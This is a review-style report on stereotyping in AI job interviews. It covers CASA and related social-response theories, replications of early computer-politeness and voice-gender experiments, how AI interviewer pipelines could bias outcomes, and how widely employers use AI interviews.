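# Stereotyping and conversational AI in hiring: do theories of social response to machines still hold?

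## The question and the terms it needs

An AI interviewer is a computer system that conducts a job interview by chat, voice or video and gives the employer a transcript, usually with a score or summary. Newer ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and able to reply appropriately to almost anything an applicant says.

Research on how people treat machines that talk is much older. From the 1990s on, experimenters found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to synthetic voices. Social-response theories explain such findings by proposing that people respond to machines with the social rules they use for other people. The best-known version is Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), which Clifford Nass and colleagues set out in 1994. According to CASA, minimal cues, such as a voice or a job that humans normally do, are enough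 to trigger those rules automatically. Nass and Youngme Moon later called this mindlessness. People apply the rules without reflecting that the other party is a machine, even though they don't believe the computer has feelings and will say so if asked.

The computers in those experiments mostly followed a script, and the participants had little or nothing to lose. An AI interviewer changes both conditions, which raises the question of whether the older findings still hold. Whether the interviewer itself stereotypes applicants is a separate question, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on the other.

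### Three things called stereotyping

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had people apply for an imaginary customer-support job at a technology company. Each applicant joined what looked like an ordinary video call with a photorealistic avatar, which was Black or white and male or female. The avatar greeted the applicant by name, asked them to say a bit about themselves, and then asked three more questions, the last about how they would handle a frustrated customer. It asked a follow-up question if an answer was very short and asked for clarification if an answer was unclear. After about three minutes, the applicant left the call, clicked a button to check the hiring decision, and watched the same avatar reject them.

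A stereotype is a belief about what members of a social group are like, applied to an individual because they belong to that group. In this interview the applicant may stereotype the avatar, for example by expecting a female interviewer to be warmer or by trusting one of her own race more, although the same software produces every face. Social-response theory is about such reactions, and the evidence for it comes from what applicants say, how they rate the interviewer and where they look.

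The system may also stereotype the applicant. In hiring, the word applies if the system's questions, scores or recommendations change with a signal of group membership while everything relevant to the job stays the same, even if the software holds no beliefs. Researchers can test for this without asking anyone how they felt, and they can often replace real applicants with invented candidates whose names are the only difference between them.

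People also respond in different ways to a system that stereotypes. A rejected applicant may suspect that her ethnicity counted against her and complain or stop applying. A recruiter who receives a skewed ranking may correct it, follow it, or never notice the skew.

Perceived bias and actual bias do not always occur together. Lau and colleagues gave every applicant the same rejection, fixed in advance, so the decision could not discriminate. (The follow-up questions could have, since a language model composed them.) An applicant who felt that the avatar had held her ethnicity against her would be describing a real experience, but her ethnicity would not have affected the decision. A résumé filter that marks down every applicant with a certain kind of name does discriminate, yet no applicant sees it work, so it's possible that none of them feels mistreated. Ratings of perceived bias, whether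 high or low, are therefore poor evidence of whether a hiring process is actually biased.

This report follows the same paper in using "sex" for an avatar's appearance, which a designer chose, and "gender" for the category with which a participant identifies.

### Agents and stakes

How far a study's results apply to a real AI interview depends on two features of the study. The first is whether the agent is scripted or adaptive. A scripted agent uses words its makers fixed in advance, regardless of what the user says, while an adaptive agent composes each turn in response to the user. A single session can contain both. For example, the avatar in the customer-support interview adapted while it asked questions but delivered the rejection in a pre-recorded video.

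The other feature is the stakes, meaning the consequences of the outcome for the participant. In a low-stakes task, such as a quiz with a computer tutor, there are few. A job interview is a high-stakes setting, but this report needs to distinguish simulated stakes from real ones. Simulated stakes are consequences that participants only imagine, such as rejection for a job that does not exist, while real stakes are consequences that happen. Lau and colleagues class their own interview as high-stakes, which is a fair description of the situation they asked participants to imagine, but participants received £4.27 for about twenty minutes regardless of how they performed.

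Crossing the two features gives a grid, on which later sections place their studies.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted agent** | Quizzes and question-and-answer tasks in the early CASA laboratories | Mock job interviews with pre-recorded video questions (simulated) |
| **Adaptive agent** | Open conversation with a language model when nothing depends on it | Mock interviews with a live avatar (simulated); AI interviews for actual vacancies (real) |

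Most of the older studies sit in the top left cell, for mostly practical reasons. Before large language models, a computer could not hold an open conversation, so the experimenter had to write its lines. Scripts are also good experimental practice. If every participant gets the same words and only the voice or face differs, any difference in response must come from the voice or face. The stakes were low because university laboratories have no jobs to offer, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a study that took someone's job away.

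Lau and colleagues conclude from their literature survey that it remains open whether existing theories hold when systems are more adaptive and the stakes are higher. A change in either direction is plausible. An interviewer that listens and follows up gives more social cues than a scripted one, which might strengthen social responses. It also gives the applicant more information than a face alone, which might reduce her reliance on stereotypes. An applicant who badly wants the job may think harder about what she is dealing with and so respond less mindlessly, or she may search the interviewer's face for signs of prejudice.

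Comparing a 1990s laboratory study with an AI interview today could not settle this, because the two differ on both dimensions of the grid and thirty years of growing familiarity with computers separate them. Studies that change one factor and hold the rest constant are more informative, but there are fewer of them than one would like.

### How an AI interviewer works

AI interview products differ considerably. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature from a large association of human-resources professionals, quotes an analyst who says they look alike from a distance but are fundamentally different. Still, a spoken interview with a language model involves roughly the same steps whoever sells it, and Lau and colleagues describe their design in enough detail to trace an answer through it. Group membership can have an influence at every step. The following paragraphs describe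 how this could happen, but do not show that it happens in any given product.

The system prompt, written before the call, gives the language model its instructions. In the customer-support interview, it set out a professional persona, the four questions, and limits on tone, formality and length. A commercial prompt would normally add the job criteria and perhaps details from the application. A criterion can disadvantage a group without naming it. For example, requiring unbroken employment counts against people who took years out to raise children. The model may also receive the applicant's name, which often signals sex and ethnicity, before the interview starts.

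When the applicant speaks, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. If it makes more mistakes with one accent, or with a speech impairment, the language model receives a garbled version of a good answer, with nothing to mark it as garbled. Some newer systems feed the audio directly to the model, so accent and pitch reach it along with the words.

The model now generates the next turn from the prompt, the conversation so far and the latest answer. The avatar in Lau and colleagues' study could acknowledge what a participant had said, ask for clarification, or probe a thin answer. Commercial systems can do more. One from Joveo, a recruitment-technology company that SHRM describes, rephrases confusing questions, switches languages mid-conversation and adjusts its style to put the candidate at ease.

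This step is the main difference between an adaptive interviewer and a spoken questionnaire, and it can lead to unequal treatment in a way that a questionnaire cannot. Suppose an applicant mentions volunteering at a mosque, and the next question is slightly more sceptical than it would otherwise have been. Her answer then affects the question after that. Two equally able people can finish with transcripts of different quality because they were asked different questions, and scoring both transcripts fairly would not correct this.

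Speech-synthesis software then reads the reply aloud and, if there is an avatar, a renderer matches its lips and expression to the sound. Lau and colleagues measured a delay of two to seven seconds in pilot tests, long enough for an occasional awkward pause. Most of the cues that concern social-response theory appear at this stage, and they relate to the interviewer's group membership. A voice has an apparent sex and an accent, and a face adds apparent race and age. Lau and colleagues gave all four avatars the same voice settings to isolate the effect of appearance.

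SHRM reports that realistic avatars have had limited adoption in hiring. Mason Swofford, chief executive of the vendor Tenzo AI, told SHRM that candidates' satisfaction fell when the company tried them and that they cost much more. Swofford recommends voice-only calls for nurses and truck drivers. Many of the interviews that employers run therefore lack visible race, the cue that avatar experiments can vary most vividly, though sex and accent remain audible.

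The system adds each turn to a transcript, including any recognition errors. In a commercial product, the language model that asked the questions, or a different one, can then compare the transcript with the job criteria and write a score or a summary. The name, the dialect and the mosque are still in the text and could affect the score. A summary can also be biased in ways a score doesn't show, for instance by calling one candidate helpful and another decisive for much the same story. The customer-support interview had no scoring step because its outcome was already fixed.

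The decision comes last. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, distinguishes systems that only recommend, systems that leave the final decision to a human, and systems that decide automatically, whether at an intermediate stage or at the end. None of the 40 works coded for the review establishes that a system can safely make the final decision alone. When the decision is automatic, a cut-off score can turn a small difference between groups' average scores into a larger difference in the rates at which they advance. When a person decides, the outcome depends on how that person uses the system's output. SHRM warns that hiring managers may treat a fluent AI-written summary as the decision itself. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not ensure that the human reads the transcript.

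### How common AI interviews are, and what they are not

The most recent figure on AI interviewing comes from a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software. The poll covered five countries, including the US, Britain and Australia. 52% of employers said they already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), a trade-press report of 19 November.

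That figure is probably too high for employers in general. When SHRM surveyed more than 1,700 human-resources professionals in December 2025, only 27% said their organizations used AI in recruiting at all, mostly for routine tasks such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. The two surveys are eleven months apart and adoption has been quick, but the respondents also differ. Recruiters are likely to work at organizations that hire a lot, and SHRM found AI in the HR departments of 60% of organizations with 5,000 or more employees, against 33% of those with fewer than 100.

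Two polls from 2025 asked specifically about interviews and found much lower shares than Greenhouse did, though both also come from companies that sell products in this market. Mearian (2025), in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*, reports a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21% of US organizations used generative AI for at least the initial interview. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* covers a poll by the résumé-building firm Resume.org in which 57% of companies used AI in hiring and 34% of those used it for interviews, or about 19% of all the companies polled. A reasonable estimate seems to be one employer in five in 2025 and a good deal more by the end of 2026, but no exact figure is available.

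In the Resume.org poll, 79% of the companies using AI used it to screen résumés, far more than used it for interviews. Surveys often count both as "AI in hiring", and sometimes include interview scheduling too. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), distinguishes AI, which learns from data, from automation, which follows preset rules. Of the British graduate recruiters it surveyed, 57% had fully automated their numerical reasoning tests. AI-only systems were most common in game-based assessments, but even there no more than 15% of employers used them.

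The difference between résumé screeners and AI interviewers is basic to the study of stereotyping. A résumé screener reads a document the applicant has already finished. It can penalize an applicant for a name or a women's college, but it has no face or voice for the applicant to stereotype, and it asks no questions, so bias can't build up from one question to the next. An AI interviewer can have all three problems.

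Résumé screening, however, affects far more people. Greenhouse estimates that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation, and it argues that AI interviews would let many more applicants have one. If employers use them that way, applicants who would once have been judged only on a document will increasingly face an adaptive agent with a real job at stake. Researchers have studied this cell of the grid least.

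## Laboratory experiments with scripted agents, and attempts to repeat them

Scripted agents in low-stakes settings occupy the opposite corner of the grid, and experiments on them go back more than thirty years. Two Stanford University experiments, one on politeness and the other on gender stereotypes, did much to persuade researchers that people treat computers socially. Writers often cite them together in support of a single theory, but the evidence on each needs separate treatment because there seems to have been a direct attempt to replicate only the politeness experiment, and it failed.

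### Politeness to a computer

People tend to give a kinder evaluation when the person they are evaluating asks for it. In *The Media Equation*, their 1996 book on the Stanford research, Reeves and Nass give the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask voters how he was doing. Voters who thought he was doing badly would rarely say so to his face, but they might tell a pollster.

Nass and colleagues tested whether people show computers the courtesy they show other people. Participants used a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It taught them 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked after each fact how much they already knew. The experimenters said the computer chose facts to suit each learner, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. After a short test, the computer reviewed the answers and praised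 its own teaching, so a polite rating would clearly be a favorable one. The text never used the word "I" or the participant's name, and it expressed no emotion. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, and the other half rated it on an identical one nearby.

Each group had ten or eleven people; accounts differ. Those who stayed at the same computer rated it more favourably. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the average ratings as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Answers given on the same computer also varied less from person to person, which fits politeness too, since polite answers vary less than honest ones. When the experimenters explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having been polite to a machine.

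Reeves and Nass describe two variations. In one, a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and people again gave less favourable answers on paper than at the computer that had taught them. In the other, the computers spoke, and the politeness effect reappeared but was no larger than with plain text. Reeves and Nass concluded that it takes very little to set off a social response.

### Male and female voices, and agents of different ethnicity

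The 1997 experiment by Nass, Moon and Green also used a computer tutor. A recorded male or female voice taught participants about "computers and technology" and about "love and relationships", and a second computer with a different voice then praised the tutor's performance. Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships, and less informative about technology, than the male-voiced one. They also found praise more convincing when it came in a male voice. Afterwards they said the voice had made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous. Tourangeau (2001), summarizing this research for survey methodologists, reports its conclusion that a cue as small as a computer's voice can trigger gender stereotyping.

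A recorded voice belongs to a real person, so participants may have been stereotyping the speaker rather than the computer. Later work used obviously synthetic speech and varied its pitch to sound male or female. The computer argued for one option in each of several dilemmas, and people accepted its advice more often when it sounded male. They also tended to trust a voice of their own sex more. This is an effect of identity match, which means that the agent's apparent sex or race is the same as the user's.

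The experiments on ethnicity had similar results. Nass and Moon (2000) report in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people identify ethnically with computer agents. People found an agent of their own ethnicity more attractive and trustworthy than one of a different ethnicity, and they conformed more to its views.

Baylor and Kim (2003), in *The Role of Gender and Ethnicity in Pedagogical Agent Perception*, randomly assigned 139 students to an on-screen tutor that appeared African-American or white, and male or female. Students perceived the male tutors as more extraverted and more agreeable than the female tutors. The difference in agreeableness would not be expected if people simply applied human stereotypes to machines, because agreeableness is, if anything, stereotypically associated with women.

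### Why a machine would get human treatment

Reeves and Nass explain all these responses by evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people who reacted at once did better than those who stopped to check. They argue that modern media engage what they call "old brains", which have no built-in way to tell a real social partner from a simulated one, so when in doubt, people treat the thing as human.

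Nass and Moon use the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness to describe what happens when people respond socially to a machine. A few familiar cues, such as words, turn-taking or a voice, trigger a script that people have used thousands of times with one another, and they stop noticing other cues that the script does not fit. Nass and Moon class politeness and reciprocity as overlearned habits, and gender stereotyping and ethnic identification as an overuse of social categories. They also found that viewers thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one, which is hard to explain by a belief that televisions are people.

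Nass and Moon therefore reject anthropomorphism as the explanation, by which they mean a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities. Reeves and Nass also argue against the suggestion that participants were being polite to the programmer. None of their participants recalled thinking of a programmer. Those who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so courtesy to that person should have raised the ratings they gave on either machine. The second point is stronger, because the first relies on participants' accounts of their own thinking, which Reeves and Nass elsewhere treat as unreliable.

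According to Reeves and Nass, people can override the social response, but this takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or attending to something else. A job applicant has good reason to think carefully about what she is talking to, but she is also busy composing her answers, which on this account should make her more prone to mindless responses.

The account also implies that experience should not weaken the effect, because brains evolve much more slowly than consumer electronics change. Reeves and Nass write, "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They chose participants who used computers every day, many of whom wrote their own programs, because they considered such people the least likely to credit a computer with feelings. Their claim about experience is perhaps the easiest of their claims to test, since it only requires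 repeating the same experiment with a later generation.

### Repeating the politeness experiment

The original effect was very large for psychology. The test statistic that Heyselaar quotes implies that the two groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call half a standard deviation a medium effect. The small sample is a reason to doubt that the effect was really so large. With ten people per group, the usual test counts a difference as significant only if it reaches about 0.94 standard deviations, so any experiment of that size that finds a significant difference will report a large one, whatever the true effect is. If the true effect had been medium, an experiment that small would have detected it less than one time in five.

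Heyselaar reran the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. She kept to the published scripts: 20 facts, 12 test questions, eight answers marked correct for everybody, and a computer that praised itself without using the word "I". Afterwards, 74 participants rated the session on the same computer and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

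Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the standardized difference between them was negligible (−0.03). The spread of answers was about the same in the two groups, at 2.2 and 2.1, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 in the original study. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is consistent with a slight politeness effect but not with one as large as the original study found.

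Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s even heavy computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new. People often respond warmly to a new technology for a while and then lose interest. She cites a study of robot tutors in which children at first learned more than they did from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. She also cites a chatbot "friend" that people rated as less likable and less intimate with every conversation. On this view, CASA holds for emerging technology but not once the technology becomes ordinary. Heyselaar finds the same pattern in earlier studies, where researchers observed social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021.

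That sorting is less convincing than the experiment itself, because she decided which technologies counted as novel after the results were known. It is not obvious that a chatbot was old technology in 2003, or that robots stopped being novel between 2016 and 2021.

A study of handheld computers also fits the novelty explanation badly. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had 25 people carry out seven tasks on a palm-sized computer or a smartphone. None of them had used a palm-sized computer before, so novelty should have made them polite. Instead, they named fewer things they liked and more things they disliked when the device was present. How well the tasks had gone seemed to matter much more than whether the device was there. With so few users spread over five devices, this is only weak evidence that novelty alone is not enough to make people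 polite to a device.

Another failed replication used a robot. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the idea in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), a later paper on the politeness experiments, and their data did not support the hypotheses. Theirs is the only attempt to repeat that paper in the online record of replications kept by FORRT, an academic network that promotes reproducible research, and FORRT classes it as failed. It was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different materials, so the change of machine could in principle explain the different result. That explanation is less plausible for Heyselaar's result, which came from a direct replication.

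Heyselaar could not obtain the original model of computer, and she points out that people now tend to assume that devices share data through the cloud. If participants thought the first computer could see what they typed into the second, they may have been polite to both, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it. Both of her groups gave 5.7, close to the 5.6 from the polite group in the original study and well above the 4.5 from the candid group, which fits this explanation. But the two studies took place almost thirty years apart on different continents, and Dutch students may simply have liked the tutor more. The original study also had a third group that answered on paper. Including one would have helped to settle the matter, since people would not expect the computer to see their written answers. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

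The title of her paper also claims more than her data support. She tested one social rule, and she says that CASA rests on many others that need their own direct replications. Her result cannot distinguish an effect that has faded from one that was never as large as it looked. If novelty drives social responses, responses to AI interviewers should be strong now, while most applicants are meeting their first one, and weaken over the next few years. If small samples exaggerated the original effect, those responses may be weak even now.

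*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still increased people's sense of a social presence, which in turn increased their liking for the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. Either growing familiarity with chatbots or an overestimate in the first study would produce this pattern, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

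### Whether people still stereotype agents

A failure to find politeness toward computers does not refute the findings on stereotypes. Being polite to a computer means acting as though it had feelings that could be hurt. To stereotype it, a person only has to notice that its voice sounds female and apply their associations with women. People could easily stereotype a computer without being polite to it, as they do with cartoon characters.

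No direct replication of the 1997 voice experiment appears to have been published. The experiment would be difficult to repeat from the paper alone, which omits some of the facts that the computer taught and includes others that are now out of date. The closest thing to a replication is a 2024 experiment by Jones and Zellou, reported in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*. They wrote new facts on the same two topics and had 85 undergraduates in California learn them online from an app called TutorBot, which used Amazon's synthetic voices. Each student heard a male voice on one topic and a female voice on the other, took a memory test, and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability. The voices had an American accent in half of the design and a Castilian Spanish accent in the other half.

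The voice's sex made no significant difference to any rating or to what students remembered. If students had applied the stereotype, they would have rated a female voice higher on love and a male voice higher on computers. Ratings of knowledge, the closest match to the 1997 result, showed no sign of this pattern (p = 0.87), and ratings of helpfulness showed a hint of it (p = 0.08). But this was the weakest comparison in the design, because each student heard either a woman on love and a man on computers or the reverse. The test therefore compared two groups of roughly forty people and could have missed a modest effect.

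Accent did affect the ratings. Students rated the Spanish-accented tutors as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful, even though they could read the facts on the screen and remembered them about equally well from either accent. Poorer learning therefore can't explain the lower ratings. Jones and Zellou suggest that changing gender norms may have removed the older effect of a voice's sex. If so, people still apply their social judgments to machines, but those judgments have changed. Jones and Zellou caution that other recent experiments do find effects of a voice's sex, including one from 2020 in which people rated a female-voiced assistant as more likable and less competent than a male-voiced one.

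Results for faces are also mixed. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, asked 359 men, women and non-binary people to rate nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral) on qualities such as likability, agency (roughly, assertiveness and competence) and communion (roughly, warmth). The apparent sex of the face had no significant effect on its own. But non-binary participants gave every type of face lower ratings, and scores on a scale of hostile sexism changed how men and women judged the agency and communion of the different faces. The lack of an overall effect can therefore hide stereotyping by some participants.

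The faces also did not speak and had no job. Reina and colleagues think subtle facial cues may not be enough to activate a stereotype, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that minimal cues are enough. Studies that give the agent a job have tended to find more stereotyping. In one experiment that Reina and colleagues review, 198 people in Singapore felt more comfortable with a masculine-looking robot for security work and a feminine-looking one for cleaning. In another, people with stronger stereotypical beliefs were more likely to link female-looking robots with care work or customer service, whereas nurses and counsellors, who knew such work first-hand, relied less on the robot's appearance. An AI interviewer has a job that carries authority, so a null result from silent faces may not apply to it.

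Stereotypes of women seem to show up most readily in judgments of warmth. *Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* reports two studies, one with avatars and one with chatbots, in which people found female agents more sociable, and agents that seemed more sociable gave a stronger sense of presence. Ratings of the agents' morality did not play the same role. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, note that people generally perceive female bots as more human-like, and that users often attribute a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even when nothing in the design suggests one. Leaving out a face and choosing an ambiguous name may therefore not make an agent neutral.

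*I'm Only Human?* (2023) describes an experiment on race in which people negotiated with a sales bot that appeared Black, Asian or white, in a home rental setting. Participants rated the Black bot as more competent and more human than the other two, and were more satisfied overall. There was some evidence that they also negotiated more favourably with it. The competence ratings were the opposite of what human stereotypes would predict.

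Participants may still have held racial stereotypes. According to one of the theories behind the study, someone who expects little of a Black agent and then finds that it performs as well as any other may rate it higher because of the surprise. Participants may also have tried not to look prejudiced, which is easier on a rating scale than in a split-second reaction. Both explanations are plausible, but together they make social-response theory hard to test. If lower ratings count as stereotyping and higher ratings count as a violated stereotype, only a null result could count against the theory. A convincing test would have to measure what people expect before the agent says anything.

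A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, would help show whether the positive or the null results are more typical, but none on agent gender specifically seems to have appeared in the past three years. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) pools experiments on text chatbots, but covers human-like cues in general. For now, the most defensible reading is that people sometimes stereotype scripted agents, that a role or an accent makes stereotyping more likely than a face alone does, and that the effect of a voice's sex is less reliable than the 1997 experiment suggested.

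### A scripted job interview

*Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) reports an early experiment on hiring, in which forty psychology students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took part in a mock interview. Aharoni and Fridlund had noticed that many of the studies behind social-response theory compared one computer with another and had no human comparison group. Such a design can show that people apply a social rule to machines, but not whether they apply it as strongly as they do to other people.

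Every student heard the same ten scripted questions, recorded in the same electronically distorted male voice. Half believed the interviewer was a person speaking over a limited internet connection, and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program. The experimenters told them that the interviewer would compare their answers with those of other candidates and decide whether to hire them, but the experimenters had already decided to accept half of each group for the job and reject the other half. The stakes were simulated, although the students may really have wanted to do well.

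The two groups did not differ significantly in their opinions of the interviewer. Students who got the job found the interviewer more likable and more expert, whether they thought it was a person or a program. But the groups behaved differently: a hidden camera recorded students smiling during an average of 13% of the questions from the supposed human and 8% of those from the supposed computer. They filled silences during 47% of the supposed human's questions and 28% of the supposed computer's. The students believed the interviewer could only hear them, so they could not have meant it to see their smiles.

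This result is close to the opposite of what CASA would predict. If social responses are automatic and people deny them on reflection, the students' smiles should have been similar for the human and the computer, while their considered opinions should have differed. Aharoni and Fridlund conclude that students worked harder to manage the impression they made on a human, and that the computer did not have equal social status. The students still smiled at the computer sometimes, so the result is compatible with a weaker version of the theory, in which people respond socially to machines but less than they do to other people.

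The similar opinions are less informative than the different behaviour, because the experiment had less than a 30% chance of detecting a difference in most of those ratings. There was also weak evidence that students whom the "computer" had rejected thought less of its intelligence and objectivity than the other students did, but with about ten people in each combination of interviewer and outcome, the difference was not statistically significant.

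## Revisions of the theory and what each predicts

The mixed laboratory results have prompted several attempts to revise CASA or replace it. The competing theories explain most of the old findings but differ in what they predict when conditions change. None was designed for job interviews, and most include little about stakes, so we have to infer what they predict about an adaptive interviewer with a real job to offer.

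### Automatic responses

The original theory sets only two conditions, which *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) draws from the early papers. The machine must give enough social cues, and people must see it as the source of what it communicates rather than a channel for someone else's words. A stapler with plastic eyes glued to it would not meet these conditions. An AI interviewer with a voice clearly gives enough cues. Some applicants may think it only passes on the employer's words, but an interviewer that bases its next question on the applicant's last answer looks more like a source than the scripted tutors of the 1990s did.

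Neither condition involves what a person stands to gain or lose. If people apply stereotypes automatically, an applicant for a real job should stereotype the interviewer about as strongly as a student with nothing to lose.

Some recent work on language models still relies on this idea. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) says that social behaviour toward computers may be a default reflex. It cites an experiment in which people rated an early AI system's irony as about as ironic and intentional as a human's. *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?* makes an evolutionary argument much like Reeves and Nass's.

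The evolutionary argument would explain why an applicant treats the AI interviewer as a person, but not why she expects a female interviewer to be warm, because people learn such expectations from their culture. A learned association can also become automatic, but its strength depends on what people have learned, and the evolutionary argument gives no reason to think experience can't change it.

### Learned scripts and novelty

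Gambino and colleagues still hold that people respond to machines mindlessly, but they argue that people who deal with machines every day develop scripts for machines alongside the ones they use with other people, and come to apply those just as unthinkingly. Fewer than 40% of US households owned a computer in 1997, so participants in the early experiments had few such scripts to draw on.

*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) cites a study that fits this account. The study compared messages to customer-service agents and found that people were 14.5% less polite to language models than to humans. The difference appeared in the first message, before the agent had done anything, so people must have brought it with them. But they may not have done so mindlessly. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that results of this kind could also arise because participants work out that they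 are dealing with a machine and deliberately treat it as one. Giving people a distracting second task would help separate the two explanations, since a mindless habit should survive distraction better than a deliberate decision.

This revision predicts that, in hiring, experienced users will respond differently from newcomers, but the direction is unclear. Gambino and colleagues review studies in which children's social responses to robots faded over time, while adults' trust in a smartphone agent grew over two months. An applicant might learn that an avatar's face reveals nothing about the software and stop stereotyping it. She might also have come to associate female voices with helpers after years of using female-voiced assistants, and find it odd when software with a female voice assesses her. In *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, Li, Cai and colleagues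 (2026) expect frequent use to make students see chatbots as tools. However, the scales in their survey of 501 students measured anxiety, trust and perceptions of AI, not frequency of use.

Heyselaar's novelty account is bolder because it predicts that social responses will decline. She suggests that within a generation people may no longer respond socially to today's chatbots and robots. But a liking for new technology should have raised the ratings of both groups in the original politeness experiment, since both had used the same technology. To explain the difference between the groups, novelty must also make people more inclined to treat the machine as a social partner, which is a separate claim.

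It is also unclear what has to be novel for CASA to apply. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) expected CASA to apply to chatbots because they are still emerging. The study showed 327 students scenes with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, the chatbot tells a student called Hannah that the cafeteria is open, she finds it shut, and she thanks the chatbot for sending her there. Participants tended to expect the chatbot to detect and respond to the sarcasm, although the voice is neutral and the chatbot cannot know that the doors are locked. People make the same mistake about human listeners. Of these students, 65.8% had extensive experience with chatbots, but only 13.8% had extensive experience with the voice function. Whether the technology was new to them therefore depends on whether it means chatbots in general or the voice function.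 The same ambiguity applies to someone who uses a chatbot every day but has never had a job interview with one.

Other evidence counts against a simple decline. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes a study of 12,000 metaphors that people offered for AI in the year after ChatGPT's release. As people became more familiar with the technology, they compared it less often to a search engine or a computer and more often attributed warmth and competence to it. However, chatbots also improved during that year, and a metaphor is a considered description rather than an automatic response. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, cites two meta-analyses that support the view that customers react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones because automated agents are less familiar. If so, reactions to AI interviewers should improve as people get used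 to them. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats CASA's core assumption as still valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception.

Comparing experienced applicants with newcomers would be a weak test of either account, because people who seek out AI may differ in other ways. Following the same applicants through several AI interviews would be a better test, as long as the software stayed the same.

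### Which cues matter most

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, wanted a theory that researchers could test. Nass and Moon had conceded that CASA did not specify when mindless behaviour would occur, and nobody had defined "enough" cues. Lombard and Xu's Media Are Social Actors paradigm extends the theory from computers to all media and divides cues into primary and secondary. Any one primary cue, such as a face, eye gaze, gestures or a human-sounding voice, should be enough to make a machine seem like a social actor. Secondary cues, such as language, motion and a machine-sounding voice, are not enough by themselves. More cues should produce stronger responses, but their quality should matter more than their number. Rich cues should also make the responses more mindless.

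On this view, a photorealistic avatar should provoke stronger and less reflective social responses than a voice-only interviewer, and a voice stronger ones than text. Stronger social responses need not mean more stereotyping, however. A face makes it easier to assign the interviewer to a race or age group, which gives the applicant more to stereotype, but an expressive face and voice also convey what this particular interviewer is like, and that information could displace the stereotype.

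The low rank of language looks doubtful now that machines can hold a conversation. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* calls language a privileged channel for social cognition because it conveys politeness, empathy and shared identity as well as information. Even in the 1990s, people were no more polite to a computer with a voice than to a text-only one. Lombard and Xu partly allow for this by treating interactivity separately, as something people infer from several cues together. They hold that interactivity should be enough on its own to prompt a social response. But nearly every AI interviewer is interactive, so the ranking can at most predict differences of degree between them.

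Part of the theory is also hard to refute. If people treat machines differently from humans, Lombard and Xu reply that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently, and that all of these responses are social. No comparison between a human interviewer and an AI one could then count against the theory. Comparisons between cues still could, if applicants in every condition were told the same thing about what they were talking to. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* notes that disclosing that an agent is AI leaves its cues in place but may change how people interpret them. Earlier findings on agents' social presence were mixed, which led Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026) to pool 165 studies in *Automated social presence in artificial agents*.

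### Favouring one's own group

Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, holds that people sort themselves and others into groups and favour their own. As Lau and colleagues recount, Tajfel found such favouritism even when the groups were arbitrary. Combined with CASA, the theory predicts that applicants will prefer an avatar interviewer that appears to share their race or sex.

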